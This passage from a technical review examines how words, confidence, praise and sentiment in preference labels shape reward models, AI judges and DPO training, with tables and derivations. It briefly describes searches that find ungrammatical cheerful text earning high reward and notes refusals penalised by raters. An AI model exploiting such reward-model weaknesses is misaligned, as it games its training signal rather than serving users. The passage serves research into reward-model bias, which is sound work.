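If the preference is real, a share of 52.4% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is the reward gap between the two versions, compared with 2 for the cake pair. With β at 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective would multiply the probability of the word-rich version relative to the word-poor one by about 2.6. Juzek and Ward are therefore right that training could turn a barely visible preference into a noticeable habit. A factor of 2.6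 could explain a word becoming two or three times as common, but hardly an 84-fold rise like that of "nuanced".

### Confident wording and unnoticed errors

The words Juzek and Ward studied are mostly neutral. Confidence is closer to sentiment, and Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied it in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. For some responses, they inserted a hidden instruction to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". For others, they instructed the model to use simple or complex language.

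One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of each response from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the responses were. Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

| Instruction to the model | Responses in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
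|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers in every condition, even though they had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They marked the most errors in the cautious responses, which contained the fewest, and missed the most in the assertive ones. Judging by these rates, they caught about one error in eleven in the assertive responses, one in five when the model had no special instruction, and more than half in the cautious responses.

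The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They match counts of about 12 in 59, 14 in 57 and 6 in 48, so the differences within the last column could easily be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Outside the cautious condition, the gap between the two columns is much too large for either problem to explain, but it is less certain how much the gap depends on assertiveness.

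More assertive responses also tended to receive higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious responses received the lowest. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may make a response seem better, but people may also judge a good answer to be more assertive. They showed some crowdworkers responses that belonged to a different prompt. The mismatch doesn't change whether a response is factually accurate, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these responses, presumably because a bad first impression affected their other judgments.

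These results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the hidden instructions changed the content of the responses as well as their phrasing. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error comparison, but the remaining cautious responses were shorter, so they contained fewer facts that could be wrong. In response to a prompt about how to make sloe gin, the assertive version from Llama 2 13B Chat described it as a "classic, delicious, and versatile drink" and began a recipe. The cautious version described it as "complex and potentially dangerous" and gave no recipe, so anyone who wanted to make sloe gin would choose the assertive version regardless of its wording.

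As this example suggests, the instructions also changed the sentiment of the responses, as scored by an automatic classifier that Hosking and colleagues used as a rough measure of assertiveness. An annotator who rated the assertive responses higher may have been reacting to their confidence, positive words, fuller answers or all three. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to edit finished responses, for example by changing "this will work" to "this should work" while leaving the recipe itself unchanged.

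### Praise and positive sentiment in ratings

Direct evidence is scarcer for praise and polarity words than for confidence. Neither Juzek and Ward nor Hosking and colleagues asked people to choose between responses that differed only in praise, warmth or negative words. The available evidence is mostly correlational, and the most detailed analysis found almost no effect.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much they valued qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and creativity in an AI system. They then held several conversations. In each, up to four models answered their opening prompt, and they rated every answer from 1 to 100. The dataset covers 21 models and 29,347 usable answers.

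Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from the same participant, so the differences can't be explained by the prompt or by how generously that person rates in general. They measured 12 features of each answer and estimated how ratings changed with each one, holding the other features, the model and the position on the screen constant. The table shows the change in rating when a feature rises by one standard deviation.

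| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Praise and validation phrases | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

The sentiment score comes from VADER, a program that applies a sentiment lexicon and some rules. The praise measure counts phrases such as "great question", "I completely understand" and "thank you for sharing". Both effects are tiny compared with the typical 52-point spread of ratings within a conversation. Chen and colleagues report standard errors between 0.16 and 0.31 for the other features in the table. If the standard errors for sentiment and praise are similar, neither effect is detectably different from zero.

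A standard deviation can be a misleading unit for rare phrases, because adding a single phrase may amount to a change of several standard deviations. If 1 answer in 20 contained a praise phrase, adding one to an answer would be a change of about five standard deviations, but the rating would rise by only half a point.

Annotators could still respond to praise or positive words without this analysis showing it. The analysis adjusts for which model wrote each answer, so any benefit a model gets from consistently praising people counts as an effect of the model rather than of the praise. The sentiment score also mixes tone with subject matter. An answer that describes a famine accurately will score lower than one that glosses over it, and if annotators prefer the accurate answer, this could cancel out a preference for cheerful words.

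An average near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Chen and colleagues estimated how much the weight on each feature varied between conversations. For positive sentiment, the standard deviation was 0.14 on their scale, or roughly 3 rating points, far more than the average effect of 0.19 points. People may therefore welcome positive wording in some conversations and penalise it in others, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this variation separately, and some of it may be noise. For praise phrases, the variation was close to zero.

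The small effect of caution phrases can be reconciled with the low scores that Hosking and colleagues found for cautious responses if people dislike unhelpful answers more than cautious words. The phrases that Chen and colleagues counted are mostly advice to be careful or to consult a professional, which can appear in a confident answer. Their model also has a separate term for refusals and disclaimers, which carries a clear penalty.

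### What people say they value

An alternative to these regressions is to ask people what they look for. Participants in PRISM said they cared most about helpfulness and factuality, which they rated 90 and 89 out of 100 for importance on average. The survey had no questions about length, formatting, sentiment or praise, and length mattered more than any other feature in the analysis.

Chen and colleagues tested whether participants who gave a quality higher priority also gave more weight to a textual measure of it. The average increase in weight was 0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), which is not detectably different from zero. This is partly because the textual measures were crude. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and hardly correlated with how factual participants thought an answer was. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants'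 impressions of each model, stated priorities did predict ratings. People who cared about factuality gave higher ratings to models that others found factual.

People's impressions of factuality depended partly on surface features. Participants judged longer answers to be more factual, much as Hosking's crowdworkers judged assertive answers to be more accurate. Someone can therefore honestly report choosing an answer for its accuracy when its length or confident tone made it seem accurate. Participants in PRISM also rated how much each quality had mattered in a particular choice, and these ratings had no detectable association with the sentiment or praise measures. We would expect this result if praise had no influence or if it influenced people without their noticing, so asking annotators for their reasons is not a reliable way to find lexical cues.

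Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Chen and colleagues didn't code any comments about tone, so it is still unknown whether people who complain about flattery also rate it lower.

### Strain as a possible reason to prefer validation

Annotators' reactions to warm wording might also depend on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer responses that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally and put off practical advice. They offer this as a hypothesis, without data from annotators. The reports of strain they cite come mainly from content moderators, who screen violent or abusive material, rather than from people who choose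 between chatbot responses.

They use invented inputs to illustrate why a small effect would matter. Suppose that 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. The overall probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. This is close to the 0.10 implied by Juzek and Ward's result, and would be just as hard to detect with 30 pairs. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, because the strained annotators all lean in the same direction.

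Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose ways to measure comforting language. One is the number of validation phrases per 100 tokens, excluding any qualified by a condition such as "if" or "but". Another is the ratio (V + 1)/(R + 1), where V is the number of sentences that affirm the user's feelings and R is the number that offer resources or solutions. Ordinary sentiment scores can't distinguish affirmation from practical help, since a reply that only soothes may be as positive as one that also suggests a doctor.

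A planned pilot study would use 200 prompts, ranging from grief and loneliness to neutral questions. It would compare Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, before preference training, after DPO and after a further round of reinforcement learning. The pilot would show whether the measures are reliable and whether comforting language increases during training. It couldn't show that human annotators caused an increase, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the DPO stage. To test the hypothesis about human annotators, researchers would need either the companies' records of what each annotator had read before making a choice, or an experiment comparing the choices of stressed and unstressed annotators.

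## What reward models learn from individual words

If the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward observed is real, it is too small to notice by reading the labels. A reward model trained on enough of those labels would still consistently give a higher score to the version with more of the tested words.

### How a tilt in the labels becomes a gap in the scores

Take the friendly swearword again, with 60 annotators in 100 preferring the reply without it, and suppose that the training data contains many pairs like this. Let p be the share of labels that favour the clean version. If the reward model scores that version higher by g, its average loss on these pairs is

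$$-p\,\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-g)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) equals p, which means

$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When p is 0.6, the gap is 0.41. The dissenting labels shrink the gap but don't remove it, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of it more precise. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which is 0.20 with 100 labels and 0.02 with 10,000.

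Annotators choose the clean reply over the one with the swearword 60 times in 100, but the reward model gives each reply a fixed score, and the clean one's is higher. A developer who uses the reward model to pick the better of the two replies will therefore get the clean one every time.

Real pairs rarely isolate a word like this. Suppose that every slur in the training data comes with a hateful claim, and that the labels imply a deduction of 2 for the combination. The labels fix the total but not how the reward model divides it:

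| Deduction for the slur | Deduction for the hateful meaning | Hateful reply with a slur | Counterspeech that quotes the slur | Hateful reply without a slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

All three reward models have the same training loss and differ only in how they score kinds of text missing from the training data. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call reliance on a feature like the slur a shortcut. A model that relies on a shortcut ranks responses well on data like its training data, but much worse where the feature no longer correlates with people's choices. A word is easier to detect than a meaning, so training may well produce a model close to the one in the bottom row, though the labels don't require this.

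### Scoring every token as an answer

A reward model returns a score for any text, so researchers can test how individual words affect the score without access to the training data. Christian, Kirk and colleagues did this with ten openly available reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The tenth was the leading 2-billion-parameter model. All ten are based on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models.

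The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of program code. Here are some of the highest and lowest scores from two models by the same developer:

| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
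|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| pathologist | −9.25 | jihadists | −11.06 |
| Hitler | −9.56 | homosexuals | −11.31 |
| raping | −9.63 | .assertFalse | −11.43 |

The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs, obscenities and words for violence, as we would expect if its training labels penalised toxic terms. But "pathologist" scored about as low as an obscenity in capital letters (−9.31). The Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments, and only one token in its vocabulary scored below "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness labels had a stronger influence on the Gemma model and helpfulness labels on the Llama model.

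### Sentiment, framing and word frequency

The researchers measured the effect of sentiment with two lexicons: AFINN, which rates words from −5 to 5, and Bing, which marks them only as positive or negative. The reward models gave positive words higher scores under both lexicons. The researchers also fitted separate slopes for positive and negative words. The slope was steeper for positive words in 8 of the 10 models (on average across models, t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05), meaning that moving from a mildly to a strongly positive word changed the score more than moving from a mildly to a strongly negative one.

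Asking for the "best" thing ever gave nearly the same result, with a steeper slope for positive words in 9 of the 10 models. Asking for the "worst" thing reversed the result, so negative words scored higher. Their slope was also steeper on average, but only 5 models showed this difference.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant frequency effect before and after Christian and colleagues controlled for each word's sentiment.

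| The question asks for the | Before controlling for sentiment | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

They compare the pattern to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have encountered often. But for "best", the pattern disappeared in most models when the analysis adjusted for sentiment, which suggests that it came largely from positive words being more common in English. The adjusted analysis can presumably use only words that have a sentiment rating, so part of the drop may come from the smaller sample, which makes any effect harder to detect. The result for "worst" is more convincing, because a preference for positive words can't explain why common words do well as answers to that question.

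Christian and colleagues also conjecture that the question annotators answer might leave reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses, the differences that matter most for safety training. Developers usually ask which response is better, and people asked to choose the better option pay more attention to good features than people asked to reject one. Researchers could test the conjecture on Anthropic's red-teaming labels, for which workers picked the more harmful response.

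### Identity terms and human rankings

The researchers compared the reward models' scores with human rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

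Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models, or about 78% of pairs.

| Item | Human rank | Average rank across reward models |
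|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The agreement between reward models partly reflects shared base models, and perhaps shared training data. Their low agreement with people is an imperfect measure of how badly they reproduce their training labels, because EloEverything's visitors chose to take part, saw pictures, and were not the annotators who produced the training data. Some items also had only six comparisons, and the resulting noise lowers tau even if a reward model is right.

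The fall of "Black people" by more than 6,000 places is much harder to explain as noise. Christian and colleagues also searched for short strings with extreme scores in the small Gemma model, and "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. They think identity terms probably appear too often in unsafe or rejected training examples, so the reward model penalises the term itself. Hate speech classifiers are known to have a similar fault.

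Chehbouni and colleagues found that words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, which seems to support this but isn't enough. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so a word in the prompt is no reason to score one lower. The identity term would also have to occur more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones, perhaps because hateful replies repeat it. These occurrences are easy to count in public data, but Christian and colleagues point out that developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to trace most such effects to their source.

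Testing the explanation also requires a comparison with other groups. If a reward model gave every group of people a low score as "the greatest thing ever", including "white people" and "Christians", the pattern would be strange but would not be a bias against minorities.

### Which of these effects are lexical cues

The high scores for positive words are weak evidence that the reward models rely on lexical cues, because the question asked for something good, and "love" is a better answer than "murder". When the question asked for something bad, negative words scored higher, so these models don't simply add a fixed bonus for positive words.

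The low scores for "Jews" under opposite questions and the advantage of common words are much better evidence. Some words also scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

The highest-scoring short answer that Christian and colleagues' search found for "worst" scored only 4.6, against 8.3 for "best", and they interpret this as another sign of a general bias against negative words. The comparison is unreliable because adding 4 points to every answer to one question would not change a reward model's training loss, so scores for different questions have no common zero.

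One-word answers are also unlike most of the text reward models are trained on, so their scores are extrapolated from longer replies. Taken literally, the 14-point gap between "LOVE" and "Hitler" implies preference odds of more than a million to one, which no realistic number of labels could establish. A word that lowers the score by 10 points as a complete answer might barely change the score of a paragraph.

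The search for longer answers helps only a little with this problem. It repeatedly replaced tokens with others that raised the reward, and one of the highest-scoring results (9.7) ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" This text resembles the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got from training without a KL penalty. It confirms that cheerful words can earn a high reward even in ungrammatical text, but a search designed to find extreme scores can't show how much such words matter in ordinary replies.

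Some of these effects may come from the base model rather than the labels. A reward model starts as a language model, which has already learned which words are common and which occur together. When Christian and colleagues tried to predict how similarly two reward models ranked tokens, the best regression used closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard (coefficient 0.69) and a shared base model (0.05). They conclude that reward models inherit some biases from the base model. The frequency effect is consistent with this, but the regression is weak evidence. The base model's coefficient is small, it was not significant when they included all four factors (p < 0.10), and every comparison comes from the same ten models.

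The labels may not come from humans either. Ye and colleagues trained their reward models on a popular mixture of eight datasets with about 796,000 pairs, and GPT-4 judged at least 45% of them. A word effect in a reward model trained on this mixture could reflect GPT-4's preferences as easily as those of human annotators.

### Penalising shortcuts during training

Ye and colleagues try to remove several shortcuts at once. (They call their method PRISM, but it has no connection with the dataset of that name.) For every response, a program measures length in characters, lexical diversity, which is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total, and sentiment. GPT-4o adds ratings for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The training loss then becomes

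$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 R$$

where Δr is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. K measures how similar the two responses are on the listed features. It is 1 if they are identical in these respects and approaches 0 as they move apart. Subtracting it means that the reward model needs a larger gap to reach the same loss on well-matched pairs, so training pushes harder on the pairs in which length or sentiment can't explain the choice. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the rewards and each feature within a batch of training examples. It is a direct charge for giving longer or more cheerful responses higher rewards.

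K increases the push only slightly. λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so for a pair with no reward gap yet, perfect matching adds only about 5%. R probably accounts for most of the effect.

On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best rival method. The same base model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss averaged 84.7% across the benchmark's four categories, though the paper also gives this average as 83.6%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can resist differences in style, the new method had the highest average of the models compared, at 71.0% against 70.1% for the runner-up. On the hardest third of that benchmark it scored 46.9%, which is worse than guessing and below the 53.0% of another Llama-based model. Ye and colleagues report no error bars, so the lead of less than one point on each benchmark may be due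 to chance.

They also report that reward's correlations with length, sycophancy and "tone" on RM-Bench fell to nearly zero. In their instructions to GPT-4o, "tone" means formality. They don't report a correlation for sentiment, so these results can't show whether the method removed any reliance on polarity words.

It isn't obvious that reward should be uncorrelated with sentiment. A reply that insults the user has negative sentiment and deserves a low reward, while a reward model has to reward negative words to correctly score answers to a question about the "worst thing ever". Particular words can also have strong effects even when the correlation across a batch is zero, if a bonus for "wonderful" offsets a penalty for "amazing". The objection to removing the correlation is stronger for helpfulness, because if the penalty covers every feature that the program extracts, it discourages the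 reward model from favouring helpful responses.

### Preserving the mix of preferences

A different remedy leaves the reward model unchanged and alters the responses it judges. Many developers train in rounds, in which the language model writes new responses, an automatic judge labels them, and DPO trains the model on the labelled responses. If the judge slightly favours one style, each round produces more of it. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to keep the mix of styles constant.

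The researchers first have GPT-4o guess why the preferred response won in each of 10,000 labelled pairs. It picks one of five reasons in each of five categories: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Small classifiers then learn to predict these reasons from the prompt alone. For each new round of prompts, the researchers adjust the predictions so that each reason is as common overall as in the original data. GPT-4o turns the chosen reasons into written instructions that accompany the prompt, and the language model follows them when it responds.

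| Training method, after four rounds | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO in rounds, with a separate reward model | 13.1% | 1,709 |
| DPO in rounds, with the model's own implicit reward | 14.2% | 2,412 |
| Instructions with randomly chosen reasons | 11.6% | 1,211 |
| Instructions with the original mix of reasons | 15.2% | 1,187 |

The method also raised accuracy on a test of harmlessness from 47% to 73%, while accuracy fell with both of the other ways of training in rounds. The instructions themselves seem to have shortened the responses, since randomly chosen reasons had almost the same effect. Kim and colleagues instead present the shorter responses as a benefit of preventing bias. Preserving the mix may explain the higher win rate.

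The method does not directly preserve human preferences. Kim and colleagues describe their starting data as human preferences, but it comes from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored the responses, and GPT-4o guessed the reasons for the preferences. The categories are also too broad to show whether a reward model responds to particular words. For example, it could penalise the word "homosexual" in every reply without changing the proportions of clear, friendly and informative responses.

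### Whether AI judges respond to the same words

Developers increasingly get labels from an AI judge, a language model instructed to choose the better of two responses. If particular words affect the judge's choices in the same way as human annotators' choices, its labels will have the same biases. Words may also affect the judge's choices in different ways, which would add new biases.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), the largest recent study of surface cues in judges, offers little evidence about individual words. It tested 50 judges on eight sets of labelled pairs, including the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the worse answer is designed to look better on the surface. On that set, the judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even when results were averaged over both orders of presentation. Always choosing the shorter answer would have agreed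 with them 79.9% of the time.

The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from a judge's internal activations. It reached 84.6%. After they removed whatever nine surface features could predict, it still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. Removing length alone had nearly the same effect as removing all nine features on the four benchmarks where they compared the two, so they call length the dominant surface confound.

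That ranking covers only the features they measured. Besides length, their appendix lists markdown, lists, code, headers, bold type, sentence length and digits. The main text also mentions position and "lexical markers", without specifying the markers. Neither list mentions sentiment, praise, insults or slurs, so the result is not evidence that judges ignore them. The result also concerns how well the features predict human labels, not how strongly each one sways a judge's verdict.

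Length is least informative on the data where toxic terms are most likely to matter. A classifier given only length predicts the human label 96% of the time on RewardBench 2, but only 51% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, and 49% on Anthropic's dialogues. Judges agree with Anthropic's labels just 58% of the time after averaging over response order, and something other than length must explain most of the disagreement. Hauptvogel and colleagues counted harmful words in the responses that GPT-4 favoured, and their counts are one hint that GPT-4 may rely on different word cues than people do.

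Mukherjee and Sitaram developed a technique that could settle the question. They found a direction in each judge's activations that represents length. Removing it eliminated the judges' length bias (from 0.41 to −0.11 on the paper's measure) without changing the judges' agreement with human labels. Researchers could look for a similar direction for sentiment or toxic terms, remove it, and count how many verdicts change.

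Their last experiment shows how a judge's mistakes can carry over to a model trained on its labels. They had a 7-billion-parameter judge label adversarial LLMBar pairs, then used DPO to train a smaller model on those labels. About 53% of the judge's labels were correct. On 80 test pairs, the trained model agreed with the human preference 46% of the time, compared with 79% after training on the probe's labels and 83% after training on human labels. With so few test pairs, 46% is indistinguishable from guessing, but the difference from the other two results is far too large to be due to chance.

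## How a whole-response loss treats the words that decided the label

If one word decided a label, nothing in the DPO loss marks that word, so training has to distinguish it from all the others in the two responses.

### The same coefficient for every token

Because a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, the log ratios in the DPO loss are sums too. Write $q_t$ for the implicit token reward of the token in position t. This is the log ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the reference model:

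$$q_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t. The quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss is the margin M:

$$M = \beta\Big(\sum_{t} q_t^{\,w} - \sum_{t} q_t^{\,l}\Big)$$

with one sum over the chosen response (w) and one over the rejected response (l).

The loss is −log σ(M), and its slope with respect to M is −σ(−M). Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient for whole responses. Splitting it into tokens gives

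$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\Big(\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^{\,w}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^{\,l})\Big)$$

where each token's probability still depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training moves against the gradient. It therefore raises the log probability of every chosen token with the coefficient βσ(−M), and lowers that of every rejected token with the same coefficient. The coefficient depends on how well the model already separates the pair, but it is the same for an insult as for "the".

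For the cake pair at the start of training, M is 0 and σ(0) is 0.5. With β at 0.1, the coefficient is 0.05.

| Words | Coefficient from the chosen reply | Coefficient from the rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| That, happens, when, a | +0.05 each | −0.05 each |
| cook | +0.05 | |
| fool | | −0.05 |
| opens, the, oven (after "cook") | +0.05 each | |
| opens, the, oven (after "fool") | | −0.05 each |

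The first four words follow the same text in both replies, so their coefficients cancel. The loss pushes down "fool" and the three harmless words after it equally, so the insult gets a quarter of the total push. If 50 words followed the insult, its share would be 1/51, or about 2%.

### Why training can still find the word

Even when every token has the same coefficient in the loss, training pushes harder on the scores of surprising tokens than on those of predictable ones. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When training raises the log probability of a token that has probability p, the gradient on that token's own score is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 for a predictable token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for a surprising one with a probability of 0.01. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*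 (2024) makes a similar point about whole responses, which is that unlikely ones get larger updates because the gradient divides by the response's probability.

The model also uses mostly the same parameters to predict both replies, so when a word appears in similar contexts in each, the update that raises its probability in one reply and the update that lowers it in the other partly cancel. The next table shows invented probabilities for the words after "cook" and "fool", under the simplifying assumption that the model predicts each word with the same parameters in both replies.

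| Word | Probability after "cook" | Probability after "fool" | Push up | Push down | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| oven | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

All of these numbers still have to be multiplied by 0.05. At the fifth word, the pushes from the two replies add instead of cancelling. "Cook" and "fool" are alternatives for the same position, so raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, and the net push is +1 on "cook" and −1 on "fool" whatever their probabilities. The push on "fool" is therefore five times as large as the push on "opens" and fifty times as large as the push on "the".

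This cancellation depends on the two replies sharing words. If the chosen reply is an entirely different text, most of the downward push on the harmless words in the rejected reply remains, and only other pairs can correct it.

With enough pairs, the pushes on words unrelated to the label often cancel out. Suppose "fool" and "oven" each occur in 10,000 pairs, "fool" always in the rejected reply and "oven" in the rejected reply half the time. If each occurrence counts as one unit, "fool" accumulates 10,000 units of downward push. The pushes on "oven" mostly cancel, typically leaving about 100 units in one direction or the other. A friendly swearword that also occurs in 10,000 pairs, and is in the rejected reply 60% of the time, would accumulate 2,000 units of downward push, 20 times what is left for "oven".

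These totals are too large in practice, because the coefficient changes as the model learns. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a small training step changes a response's log probability in proportion to the difference between how often the response actually wins and how often the current model implies it should. For two replies that differ only in the swearword, the push therefore stops, as it does for a reward model, once the model implies a 60% preference for the clean one.

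As training updates add up across examples, they can lower the probability of words that often appear in rejected responses, whether or not those words caused the rejection. For example, "unfortunately" can become less likely just because it appears in refusals.

### A map of implicit token rewards

After training, researchers can calculate $q_t$ for each token to see where the model has changed. Christopoulou and colleagues mapped these values for a single pair of film-review completions, where "pretty" and "weak" stood out amid stray high values on other words. "Pretty" comes from "the acting was pretty good" in the chosen completion, and "weak" from a storyline that "is weak in the beginning" in the rejected one.

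The map fits the idea that sentiment words accumulate a signal while most others average out, but the high value for "weak" is odd. Darker shading means that the trained model gives the word more probability than the reference model does, and training towards positive reviews should have made "weak" less likely. The choice of reference model, labelled "original GPT2-Large" in the caption, may explain this. If that means GPT2-Large before any training on film reviews, the map also includes the effect of that training, which would make both "weak" and "pretty" more likely because reviewers use them often.

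It is also odd that "pretty" stands out, when "good" is the word that makes the sentence positive. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, provide a possible reason. They show that in a model that has fully solved the training objective, β times the implicit token reward equals

$$r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the token itself and V is a measure of the reward still to come, given the text so far. A token can thus have a high value because it makes a rewarded word more likely to follow.

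In an invented example with β = 1, a positive review earns a reward of 1 at the end and any other review earns 0. The reference model would finish half its reviews positively after "the acting was", 80% after "the acting was pretty" and all of them after "the acting was pretty good". V is the logarithm of the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$, so it rises from 0.62 to 0.86 and then to 1. Each word's implicit reward is the increase in V, which is 0.24 for "pretty" and 0.14 for "good", although the classifier may have reacted to "good" alone. Implicit token rewards therefore don't show which words decided the label.

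The same paper proves that DPO can represent any assignment of rewards to tokens, but labels for whole responses may still lead the model to the wrong assignment. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports only that DPO can pass the reward to key tokens "to some extent".

### When the chosen response also becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. In the earlier example, the "cook" reply became twice as likely as under the reference model and the "fool" reply a quarter as likely. The loss would be the same if the "cook" reply became half as likely and the "fool" reply a sixteenth as likely.

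Both responses often become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement when training lowers the average log probability of the chosen responses even as the loss falls. The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

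Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how it comes about. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities, that is, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each response more likely. After one small DPO step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

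$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where C is the step size times the coefficient βσ(−M). The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how far the two directions overlap. Suppose that $\|g_w\|^2$ is 10, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 16 and the inner product is 12. The chosen response then changes by −2C and the rejected one by −4C. The margin has grown, as the loss requires, but both responses have become less likely. If the chosen response had the larger gradient, both could become more likely instead. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger one.

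They also analyse pairs like the cake pair, which differ by one word in the middle. To a first approximation, one DPO step leaves the words before the difference unchanged and makes the differing word in the chosen response more likely. The shared words after it become less likely, as in the column of net pushes above. This result assumes they are more probable after the chosen word than after the rejected one. A longer shared ending therefore lowers the chosen response's probability further.

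To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets such as "1 week to my Birthday!", with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. They varied the words around the label:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Positive. | Negative. | Rose |
| Positive sentiment. | Negative sentiment. | Fell |
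| Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Negative sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |

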